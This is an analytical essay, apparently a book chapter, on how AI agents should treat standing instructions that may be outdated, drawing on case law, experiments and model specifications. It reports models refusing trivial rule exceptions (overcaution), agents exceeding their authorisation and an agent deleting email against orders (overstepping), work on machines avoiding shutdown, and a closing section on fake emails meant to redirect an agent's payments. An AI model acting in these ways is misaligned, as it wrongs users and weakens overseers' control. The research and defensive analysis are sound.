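An agent that acts on a guess about what its principal would want can be liable if it could have asked, as the English case Springer v Great Western Railway (1921) shows. The railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London. Bad weather delayed the ship, a strike then delayed unloading at Weymouth, and some of the tomatoes went bad. The company sold them locally without contacting the owner, perhaps because it thought any owner would prefer a poor price to a rotten cargo. The Court of Appeal held it liable because it could have asked him.

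### Why bargains are harder to escape

The manager can cancel the box order at any time, but the company can't cancel a contract with S so easily. Suppose it has agreed to buy 320 boxes a week for a year, at a total cost of £133,120. It isn't released from the contract just because it wouldn't have signed if it had known that the warehouse would close.

In English law, a change of circumstances ends a contract only if it makes performance radically different from what the parties agreed to. Lawyers call this frustration. In Krell v Henry (1903), a man had hired rooms overlooking the route of Edward VII's coronation procession, which was postponed when the king fell ill. The rooms were still available, but the court excused him from paying the remaining £50 because both sides had understood the procession to be the basis of the contract. In National Carriers v Panalpina (1981), a council closed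 the only road to a warehouse for about 20 months of a ten-year lease. The House of Lords held that the tenant still had to pay rent, although it could not use the warehouse during the closure.

The bar is higher for contracts because the other party relies on the agreement. S may have hired staff or turned away other customers, and its price may reflect the risk that the market will change. If a buyer could escape by showing that it wouldn't have agreed had it known the future, every contract that turned out badly for one side could be challenged. A manager who withdraws an instruction from a software agent doesn't usually disrupt anyone's plans in this way, though it may affect people who depend on the agent's work.

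Treaties are at least as hard to escape. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if three conditions hold:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms the obligations that remain.

Hungary relied on this rule when it tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It cited the political upheaval in eastern Europe, the project's worsening economics and new environmental knowledge. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that these changes were not radical enough, even when taken together.

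A state also can't rely on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty, and English courts refuse to treat a contract as frustrated by a party's own choice. The same objection would apply to a purchasing agent that ended the lease on Unit 4 to free itself from the box order.

### What software agents lack

The courts in these cases had help that a purchasing agent usually won't have. In Mrs W's case, a lawyer acting on her behalf argued for upholding the refusal, the hospital and her daughters argued against it, and the judge could question the doctors. In AB's case, an outside expert showed that the hospital had relied on incorrect records of its own. An agent deciding whether the manager would still want boxes has to argue both sides itself, using whatever documents it can find.

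Courts can also spend far more time on each decision than an agent can. Mrs W's hearing took nearly four hours, which was fast, and about nine months passed between AB's doctors receiving his living will and the ruling that it was valid and applicable if genuine. While a court decides, the Act lets doctors continue life-sustaining treatment, since a patient who dies can't benefit from a later ruling. No company would hold a four-hour hearing over a £2,560 order for boxes, and an agent with many instructions may face such questions every day.

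An agent can usually ask its manager whether an instruction still applies. An advance refusal of medical treatment applies only once the patient can no longer decide, so judges have to consider what the patient would have wanted. Their rulings are therefore a poor precedent for an agent that guesses when it could ask.

Liability also differs between doctors and software agents. Doctors who withhold treatment are protected if they reasonably believe that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and doctors who treat are protected unless they are satisfied that one does. Ruck Keene cites the case of Brenda Grant, whose family received £45,000 after a hospital fed her by tube for 22 months against her advance decision. A software agent can't pay damages or lose a licence. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so section 3.09 doesn't apply directly to a purchasing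 program, and the company generally answers for the program's mistakes.

Courts have begun to consider what happens when a program follows its instructions in circumstances nobody expected. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. Most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended, found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake, and held the exchange liable for cancelling the trades. Lord Mance dissented because he would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the prices, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

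## How people and language models judge unstated exceptions

People settle most unstated exceptions in seconds, although courts hear long arguments about a few hard cases. For example, a customer at a deli who drops a spoon might walk past the queue to ask for another. Psychologists and legal philosophers have run experiments on how people make such judgements, and other researchers have since put similar questions to language models. The people and models in these experiments already know what is unusual about each case, so the experiments don't test whether they would notice a change.

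### When people allow an exception

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against jumping a queue. They wrote 25 short scenarios set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and analysed the answers of the 301 participants who passed an attention check. For each scenario, participants said whether it was acceptable to skip the queue. They also rated how much better or worse off skipping would make the person who did it and the others in the queue, and how much better or worse off everybody would be if all people in the same situation skipped.

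Support for skipping the queue varied by degrees across scenarios. If people had applied a flat ban, nearly everyone would have said no every time. A ban with one built-in exception, for people who don't want the main thing the queue is for, didn't explain the pattern either.

The rating about everybody doing it was the one most closely related to people's verdicts, while the benefit to the person skipping had no detectable influence. An agent with a standing instruction can also usefully ask "What if everybody did it?", because it will probably meet the same case again. If it exceeds a spending limit whenever the excess seems trivial, the company in effect has a higher limit.

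### A rule's text and its purpose

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the wording alone settled clear cases, such as an ordinary car. Fuller replied that nobody can apply even a simple rule without considering its purpose, and asked whether the ban would apply to a wartime truck mounted on a pedestal as a memorial.

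In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested which of the two better describes how people think. In one experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including a ban on shoes in a house whose owner wants to keep the floor clean. The percentages below are estimates across all four rules.

| What the action goes against | Example | People who say it breaks the rule |
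|---|---|---|
| Neither text nor purpose | Clean bare feet | 4% |
| Purpose only | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Text only | Brand-new shoes | 62% |
| Both | Dirty boots | 93% |

Both text and purpose affected people's judgments, but text mattered more. People with legal training gave similar answers. The rule about vehicles in the park was the only one that didn't fit this pattern, apparently because most people didn't consider the toy car in the scenario to be a vehicle.

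A rule's text and purpose don't fully explain how people judge whether it was broken. In another experiment, 272 people considered a restaurant that bans dogs so that they won't bother customers. About 90% said that a quiet dog in a handbag, easily mistaken for a toy, broke the rule, but only 48% said that a guide dog did. People gave the two animals similar ratings for how well they fit the word "dog" and how much of a nuisance they were. The participants may have considered the owner's need for the guide dog, or laws that let guide dogs in.

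These people were judging whether somebody had broken a rule, not whether that person had done the right thing. If the percentages carried over to the box order, most people would say that an agent followed its instruction if it filled the closing warehouse and broke it if it held the order, though they might still prefer the agent that held the order.

### One cent over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked people and models what they would do in ten scenarios, each with a stated policy and six versions of the case. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between one cent and $15 more than that, depending on the version. The 303 human participants, all in the United States, each answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario.

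Thirteen models answered all the versions several times:

- **OpenAI**: o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini
- **Anthropic**: Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5
- **Google**: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite
- **Meta**: Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout

When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy it. On an otherwise empty road, 83.3% would run a red light to help someone who had fainted. People's answers depended on the size of the breach. If a pizza chain delivers only within 10 miles, 59.6% would deliver to a customer 10.01 miles away, but only 9.4% to one 25 miles away. The models mostly refused, however small the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version. Claude models did so in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

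Changing the prompt helped little. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to buy the $10.01 flour, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the overspending. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

These gaps overstate the disagreement somewhat. DiSorbo and colleagues set most of the models to give their most likely answer every time, so a model's refusal rate for a given case was usually close to 0% or 100%. Even a model that always sided with the majority would differ from people by 40 points on the 10.01-mile pizza delivery, because 40% of people refused to make it. But this can't explain the flour case, where the models disagreed with nearly everyone.

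The scenarios also leave out the kind of exception that matters most for the closing warehouse, which is not doing something the instruction calls for. In all ten, making an exception means doing something the policy forbids, so a merely cautious model gives the same answers as one that takes rules literally. In the warehouse, a cautious agent would hold the order and a literal one would place it. The study therefore doesn't establish what these models would do there, and the models had no way to phone the friend.

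### Training on people's answers

DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers, making a separate version for each scenario. Some versions learned only from people's "yes" or "no", and others also learned from the reasons people gave, such as not holding a customer responsible for a shirt that arrived torn. The table gives the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points.

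| Model | Before training | After yes-or-no answers | After answers with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, training on explanations is critical. GPT-4o's results fit that claim, since it did better when trained on 50 answers with explanations than on 303 without, but Gemini did slightly better with the unexplained answers. The GPT-4o comparison is uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected much of the training data. The yes-or-no result covers four scenarios and the result with reasons covers five.

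Some of the improvement carried over to scenarios a model hadn't trained on. After training with reasons, the gap on those scenarios was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini.

A model could narrow the gap just by saying yes more often, without learning which exceptions people accept. To check for this, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the six versions, which could pair a model's answers about flour at $10.01 with people's answers about flour at $25. Of the 720 possible orders, the correct one gave the closest match between models and people, so the models had learned something about which breaches people consider small.

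### Understanding a rule and acting on it

The models' refusals don't seem to come from misunderstanding what rules are for. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave models cases like Struchiner's, including some they wrote so that the first models they tested couldn't have seen them in training. Both the rule's text and its purpose influenced every model's judgement of whether somebody had broken it. For four newer models, the correlation between the model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91.

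Both studies tested GPT-4o. It considered a rule's purpose when judging whether someone else had broken the rule, but it rarely made an exception when it had to decide what to do itself. This may be because training models to follow instructions affects what they do more than how they judge other people. The difference may also come from the scenarios, which were not the same in the two studies.

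Repeated answers from the same model also varied less than answers from different people. On a seven-point scale, the standard deviation of answers to a case was 1.16 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4o, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible. A firm answer from a single model may therefore hide disagreement among people.

People interpret rules more literally when they have time to think. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues describe, breaking a rule's text made people about 48 percentage points more likely to call something a violation when they had four seconds to answer, and 66 points more likely when they had to wait 15 seconds. The effect of going against the rule's purpose fell from 39 points to 24.

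For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the text instead fell from 79 points to 69 when Nunes and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change.

### Agents that exceed their permission

Agents also make the opposite error, setting aside limits that still apply. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified which actions would exceed the user's permission. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum. In every task, the agent was able to overstep but didn't need to in order to finish.

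Zhang and colleagues ran four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three agent programs, with reasoning effort set to low or high. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 set-ups, and set-ups that finished more tasks didn't overstep any less.

The researchers built the tasks around pressures to overstep, so this rate doesn't apply to everyday use. Some tasks contain malicious text meant to take control of the agent. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as a vague request (23.5% of runs), than with malicious text (17.6%).

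Zhang and colleagues counted what agents did, not why, so 19.2% is not the rate at which agents wrongly decide that a limit has lapsed either. An agent may also overstep because it misread the limit, never considered it or lost track of it.

Agents tended to repeat their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each set-up. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one overstep. Only 24.3% did, which suggests that a given set-up usually either keeps within its permission on a task or keeps exceeding it. An agent that behaves well the first few times it carries out a standing instruction will therefore probably continue to do so while conditions stay the same, but one that oversteps may do it every time.

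Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't establish that asking prevents overstepping, since the same caution could lead an agent both to ask and to stay within its limits. In 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked its first question only after it had first overstepped.

### A forgotten instruction

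In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had followed the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her much larger real inbox, it started deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

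The agent apparently lost the rule about waiting for approval when it had to condense the contents of the inbox to fit them into its working memory. If so, it didn't make an exception to the rule, because it no longer had the rule. The rule still applied, since Yue wanted to approve each deletion and had more reason to after the agent moved from a test inbox to real email.

When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. This is weak evidence that the agent had the rule in memory during the deletions, since her question had just reminded it. But forgetting the rule doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop.

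One could test the explanation by running the agent again with the rule restored just before it acts. The problem was memory if the agent then waits for approval, and disregard for the rule if it still deletes the messages.

An agent that has lost an instruction needs a different remedy from one whose instruction is outdated. Better judgement about exceptions won't help an agent that has lost the instruction. It needs the rule stored where condensing can't remove it, or an email program that won't delete anything without approval. Neither safeguard would help an agent with an outdated instruction. If the purchasing agent reread its order to fill the warehouse every Friday, it would still buy boxes for an empty building.

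The tasks Zhang and colleagues built include both kinds of problem. In some, the agent reads a large amount of material and loses track of a limit it read early on. In others, an expired instruction still seems to apply, although the agent could find out that circumstances have changed. The paper gives no separate rates for the two, so it's unclear which is more common.

### Both errors in one model

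The exceptions study and the overstepping study had no models in common, so they don't establish that a single model both refuses reasonable exceptions and ignores limits that still hold. Some other results suggest that one model could do both. In Xu and Wu's tests, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file, arguably following the file too strictly and changing the code too freely.

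The results for Claude Sonnet 5 are a weaker hint of a connection. At higher reasoning effort, the model gave less weight to a rule's text in the experiments by Nunes and colleagues and overstepped more often in those by Zhang and colleagues (19.6% of runs, up from 16.2%), but the two changes may be unrelated.

A single action can involve both errors: following a stale instruction and exceeding a permission. If the manager allows the purchasing agent to spend £5,000 a week during the busy season, the agent makes both errors if it is still spending that much two months after the season ends.

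Researchers can also disagree about which action is the error. DiSorbo and colleagues count refusing the $10.01 flour as a failure to match human judgement. Under Zhang and colleagues' approach, buying it could count as overstepping, because the agent broke the friend's limit. The right answer may depend on what else the agent can do. If supplier S raised its price from £8 to £8.01, 500 boxes would cost £4,005, which is over the manager's limit. The agent could order 499 for £3,996.99 and mention the missing box, whereas keeping to the limit on the flour may mean that no cake gets made.

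The right training for a model depends on whether it has the wrong general attitude to rules or can't tell which cases justify an exception. Suppose a test contains 100 cases where a limit still applies and 100 where nearly everyone would make an exception, and a model departs from the limit in 20 cases of each kind. It makes 20 unjustified departures and refuses 80 reasonable exceptions. Neither "too rigid" nor "too free" describes this model well, because it departs equally often whether or not there is a good reason. Training it to be more flexible might raise its departures to 50 in each kind of case, and training it to be stricter might lower them to 5, but neither would teach it to recognize when an exception is justified.

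The shuffling test showed that the fine-tuned models in the exceptions study learned some of the difference. But DiSorbo and colleagues tested them only on written questions, so nobody knows whether the same training would make an agent with access to a bank account or an inbox overstep more often. Developers could check by running Zhang and colleagues' tasks on an agent before and after the training.

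Training examples could also come in pairs that look alike. In one version, the friend set the $10 limit because she guessed that flour costs about that much. In the other, $10 is all the money she has. Buying the flour is right only in the first version, so to pass both, a model would have to base its decision on the reason for the limit.

Pairs like this need cases on which people mostly agree. When people split almost evenly, as they did over the guide dog, marking one answer as correct would train the model to disagree with about half of them.

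## Choosing between carrying on, adapting, pausing and asking

An agent that suspects its instruction is outdated can carry on, adapt what it does, pause until it knows more, or ask the manager. The best choice depends on how likely it is that the instruction no longer serves its purpose, and on how bad each mistake would be.

### Working out the expected costs

Suppose the warehouse has run out of boxes, so this Friday's order would be for 500 boxes, at a total of £4,000. The agent has read the landlord's email and, after considering what the manager would want, estimates a 30% chance that nobody needs the boxes. S doesn't take returns, so an unneeded order would waste the full £4,000. If the agent pauses and the company does need the boxes, a rush delivery on Monday adds £200. Asking the manager takes £25 worth of their time. The agent could also order just 100 boxes for £800 and pay £30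 for a second delivery if the company needs the rest.

| Option | Cost if the company needs the boxes (70%) | Cost if it doesn't (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on: order 500 | £0 | £4,000 | £1,200 |
| Adapt: order 100 | £30 | £800 | £261 |
| Pause | £200 | £0 | £140 |
| Ask | £25 | £25 | £25 |

The expected cost weights each outcome by its probability, so carrying on has an expected cost of 0.3 × £4,000 = £1,200. The agent should ask, and pause if nobody answers.

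These figures are invented, and a real agent would have to guess most of them, but a rough guess is often enough. If *p* is the chance that nobody needs the boxes, carrying on costs £4,000*p* and pausing costs £200(1 − *p*). Asking is cheaper than carrying on when *p* is above 0.6%, and cheaper than pausing when *p* is below 87.5%. It is always cheaper than adapting, which costs at least £30. An agent that can't tell whether *p* is 10% or 60% should therefore ask.

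The probability matters more when there is nobody to ask. The agent should then carry on if *p* is below about 1%, order the 100 boxes if it is between 1% and 17.5%, and pause if it is above 17.5%. At 5%, for example, the small order has an expected cost of £68.50, compared with £190 for pausing and £200 for carrying on.

### Reversibility, reachability and interruptions

Now suppose S will take back unused boxes for a £50 fee. The expected cost of carrying on is 0.3 × £50 = £15, which is less than the cost of a question, so the agent should place the order without asking. Its beliefs about the warehouse haven't changed, but a mistake is now cheap to undo.

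That assumes somebody does undo it. If the boxes arrive at a closing warehouse and there is a 10% chance that everyone misses the return deadline, the expected cost of carrying on rises to £133.50, and the agent should ask after all. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, makes a related distinction. It prefers steps the model can easily reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse.

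A pause also stops being reversible after a while. Holding the order over a weekend may cost £200, but holding it for a month could lose the company a customer.

Asking is only useful if someone answers in time. If the manager replies before the deadline with probability *r*, and the agent otherwise pauses, asking costs

£25 + (1 − *r*) × £140

This is less than the £140 for pausing straight away as long as *r* is above 18%. So the agent should ask even a manager who usually doesn't reply, but not one who is on a plane until Monday. It can also raise *r* by asking on Tuesday, when the landlord's email arrives, instead of on Friday afternoon.

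The manager also has to think before answering. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager approves the order without thinking about it. This adds 0.3 × 0.1 × £4,000 = £120 to the cost of asking, which brings it to £145 and makes pausing slightly better. OpenAI similarly warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

Each needless question therefore takes up the manager's time and also makes later answers less reliable. In the earlier example with 20 implicit preconditions, there was a 2% chance each week that at least one would fail. If any failure wasted a £4,000 order, carrying on would cost £80 a week on average, and by that calculation the agent should ask every Friday. The questions would cost £1,300 a year, and by the time the warehouse closed, the manager might be approving orders by reflex. The agent would do better to ask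 only in weeks when it has a specific reason for doubt.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as a set of considerations rather than a single mechanical rule. The model should avoid irreversible actions and bad surprises, but balance this against finishing the task quickly and effectively. This is realistic, since few users could supply a table of penalties for side effects, but it leaves the model to weigh the considerations itself.

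### Obedience and inferred wishes

The calculation lets an agent depart from its instruction whenever its own estimates favour doing so. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) formalises the resulting trade-off. In its model, a person gives a robot a new order at every step. The person has fixed preferences that the robot doesn't know. The orders tend to serve those preferences, but the person sometimes makes mistakes. The robot may follow the order or do something else.

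An agent that infers a person's preferences from all their orders so far can correct some of the mistaken orders that an obedient agent would carry out. Suppose a manager tells the agent each week which of two suppliers to use, and names the one that suits the company better 80% of the time. An obedient agent then uses the better supplier 80% of the time. If the same supplier is better throughout, an agent that follows the majority of the last five orders uses it 94% of the time, but it gains this advantage only in the weeks when it disobeys.

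Milli and colleagues proved that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. How often the robot disobeys depends on how it infers those preferences. A robot that adopts whatever preferences best explain the orders it has received always obeys the first order, because the best explanation of a single order is that the person was right to give it. The purchasing agent is in a similar position because it has only one instruction for the whole year.

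The advantage can disappear if the robot misunderstands what people care about. A robot that ignores something important can do worse than an obedient one. Suppose the manager has named S forty times and then names T, because S has started delivering late. An agent that ignores delivery times would take this for a mistake and buy from S again. A robot that allows for too many considerations, on the other hand, tends to be more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore looked at how a robot might detect that its model was wrong, and suggested that robots should choose when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

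Later work found more ways for such reasoning to go wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) uses a similar model to construct cases in which a programmer's error removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) lets the person and the machine have different information. Even if the person is perfectly rational and the machine shares their goals, the machine then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because the person may lack a fact that the machine has. Letting the two communicate a little can make the machine defer less.

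The purchasing agent may well know something the manager doesn't, such as what the landlord's email says. If it can pass this on before Friday, it has much less reason to overrule anyone.

### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies set some rules for this choice rather than leaving it entirely to a model's estimates. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, a later message replaces an earlier instruction if it comes from a source with the same authority and either contradicts the instruction or makes it irrelevant, for example by changing the context. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming the earlier context still matters, where that is plausible. It should also consider how much time has passed between messages.

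Under these rules, the manager could end the box order by writing "We're moving out of Unit 4 and won't need supplies there", without mentioning the order. The landlord's email couldn't end it, because the email is tool output, which has no authority. But OpenAI also tells the model to lean towards asking before any costly action if an instruction seems out of line with what the user otherwise appears to want. The email can be evidence of such a mismatch, which gives the agent a reason to ask about the order. The calculation also favours asking.

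If nobody answers, the 2025 version favours pausing. An agent that is unsure of the user's goals should err on the side of caution and minimise the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause.

OpenAI replaced that version several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One example in the new version is close to the box order. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model has standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but it must still stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next. The payment would be within the limit, but a change of bank details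 is a common sign of fraud, and asking for confirmation takes little effort.

In another example, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if they confirm. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking, because the instruction was about impulses and a question would interrupt the user for no purpose.

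In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi argues that users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, so that undoing such an instruction takes considerable effort. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The invoice example seems to have this problem, since almost any sensible rule would have the agent stop. A harder example would be an invoice with the usual bank details for a service the company may have stopped using.

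The new version also limits what a model may do with its guesses about people. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI allows a model to point out that a user might regret an angry email, but not to treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports a related rule that preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. So if the purchasing agent infers that the manager would now prefer T, it should mention this and keep buying from S.

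Both versions are strictest about an agent's scope of autonomy, the agreed limits on what it may do without asking. Under the 2025 version, the model must stay within this scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest, and should seek approval for a wider scope instead. Clubic reports that the 2026 version keeps this rule. But OpenAI has relaxed its guidance on side effects to a user-level principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), so users can explicitly override it, for example by telling an agent to delete files without making backups.

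Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It acknowledges that waiting for a human can take a lot of time, and encourages Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as asking a question while continuing other work or making its choices easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The constitution also asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply to the case at hand.

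The constitution has a passage that applies to the sentry on the lawn. If Claude notices that no human is aware that a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close, or at least seek human attention before continuing. The agent can then treat a lack of supervision as a reason for doubt, even if nothing else has changed. Taken too far, this would undermine standing instructions, which people give so that they can stop paying attention. The agent therefore has to distinguish a manager who has forgotten the box order from one who remembers it and has chosen not to watch.

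Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, puts more weight on human control. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must stay within their authorised scope and respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that they may not expand their own goals and should fail a task if finishing it would break one of the code's rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft and planned to revise it before using it from 2027.

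These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and some of the agents that overstepped in Zhang and colleagues' tests ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Doing less but never more

The companies' rules on scope suggest that when circumstances change, an agent may do less than it has permission to do, but never more. None of the companies states the principle in quite this form. If the warehouse is closing, the purchasing agent may hold the order or buy fewer boxes. It may not hire a removal van, even if it is sure that the company will need one.

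The main argument for this is that news of the closure can remove the agent's reason for using its permission to buy boxes, but only the manager can give the agent permission to hire vans. Predicting that the manager would give it is not enough.

The rule also limits the damage from bad reasoning. An agent that wrongly concludes the warehouse is closing can leave the warehouse short of boxes for a few days. If the agent could also act on that conclusion in new ways, it might end the lease or tell customers to send their returns elsewhere. And a manager who knows the agent will never exceed its limits can work out the most it could spend in a year (52 × £4,000 = £208,000) without predicting what it will conclude.

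It isn't always obvious what counts as doing less. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), one of Microsoft's test scenarios checks whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing completed steps on its own initiative. Reversing them is a further action, even though it might look like a more thorough way of stopping, and somebody may already be using the files. By the same reasoning, an agent that learns of the closure on Saturday may hold next Friday's order, but needs permission to send back the boxes that have just arrived.

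Dropping a prohibition leads the agent to do more, not less. Suppose the manager has told the agent not to pay invoices from supplier T because of a dispute, and the agent then reads that the dispute is over. If the agent dropped the instruction, it would make payments that the manager had forbidden. It should keep following the prohibition until someone lifts it, even though the prohibition is probably stale. So the rule has to apply to what the agent does in the world, not to how many of its instructions it follows.

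A more serious objection is that stopping can do harm. Suppose a clinic's agent reorders a patient's insulin every month for £100. A message suggests that the patient may have changed treatment, and nobody at the clinic answers the agent's question about it. The agent puts the chance that the patient no longer needs the insulin at 30%. If we very crudely value the harm of leaving a patient without insulin at £50,000, carrying on has an expected cost of £30 (30% of £100) and pausing has one of £35,000 (70% of £50,000). With these figures, the agent should carry on unless it is more than 99.8% sure that the patient no longer needs the insulin.

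This is consistent with the rule, which permits an agent to do less but doesn't require it. But it is a good reason not to turn the rule into "when in doubt, stop". OpenAI's 2025 version tells models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. That is sensible when the request is to write something dangerous, but could be harmful if an agent did it whenever it was unsure.

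In other cases, following the rule causes the harm. Suppose a clinic lets an agent spend up to £100 on insulin, and only with its usual supplier. That supplier has run out, but another has it for £130. If nobody answers the agent's request for approval, the agent has to let the stock run out over £30. The clinic would almost certainly approve the purchase, and a human assistant who refused to make it would look absurd.

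One reply is that the clinic should agree on a fallback beforehand, such as letting the agent spend up to £200 with the second supplier whenever the first can't deliver and less than ten days' stock is left. The agent then never has to exceed its permission. A fallback also needn't be to stop immediately. A driverless car that can no longer cope should usually pull over, because stopping in its lane could cause a crash. But because of the qualification problem, the clinic can't foresee every case, such as the second supplier running out as well.

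Another reply is to give the agent some emergency authority. English law does this for people and calls it "agency of necessity". In Great Northern Railway v Swaffield (1874), nobody came to collect a horse that had arrived by train, so the railway company put it in a stable. The court made the owner pay for the stabling, although he hadn't agreed to it. But the authority is narrow, and the railway company in the Springer case lost because it could have asked the owner of the tomatoes before selling them.

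Software agents make so many decisions that even a low false alarm rate would be a problem. Suppose agents with this authority make a million decisions, of which 100 involve real emergencies. They recognise 95 of these, but also mistake nearly 10,000 of the other cases (1%) for emergencies. Fewer than 1% of the emergencies they act on would be real. This is the best argument for OpenAI's refusal to allow exceptions, because a model permitted to exceed its limits when its confidence is high enough will mostly do so by mistake.

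The false alarms become less of a problem if something other than the agent's own judgement determines whether there is an emergency. The clinic could let the agent spend up to £500 on any approved medicine if the stock record shows less than three days' supply and the on-call pharmacist hasn't answered for an hour, provided that it reports the purchase at once. A separate program could check the first two conditions before releasing the money. Since the clinic has granted this authority in advance, the agent can use it without breaking a strict rule against leaving the agreed scope.

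If the clinic has arranged neither a fallback nor an emergency authority, a strict agent can only keep trying to reach someone while the insulin runs out. Running out of cardboard boxes would be an acceptable result of keeping the agent within its limits, but running out of insulin would not. The clinic therefore shouldn't put the agent in charge of the insulin order until it has arranged at least one of these safeguards.

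## False claims that an instruction is out of date

On a Thursday, the purchasing agent receives an email saying that supplier S has closed and that orders and payments should go to a new account at another company. If this is true, the weekly instruction is out of date, and the agent has to buy its boxes elsewhere. If it is false and the agent believes it, the agent will pay £2,560 to a stranger on Friday and could keep doing so every week until somebody notices.

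If an agent can drop or change instructions that are out of date, outsiders have a reason to fake signs that an instruction is out of date. An agent that never questioned its instructions would not be fooled by this email, but it would also fill the warehouse that is closing.

### Three aims

Someone who makes a false claim of this kind may want any of three things:

| Aim | What the message claims | What the agent does if it believes the message |
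|---|---|---|
| Remove a restriction | The finance director has suspended the £4,000 limit | Spends more than the manager allowed |
| Redirect an action | S has closed and payments should go to a new account | Pays the wrong company |
| Stop useful work | The warehouse is closing and needs no more boxes | Places no order, and the warehouse runs out |

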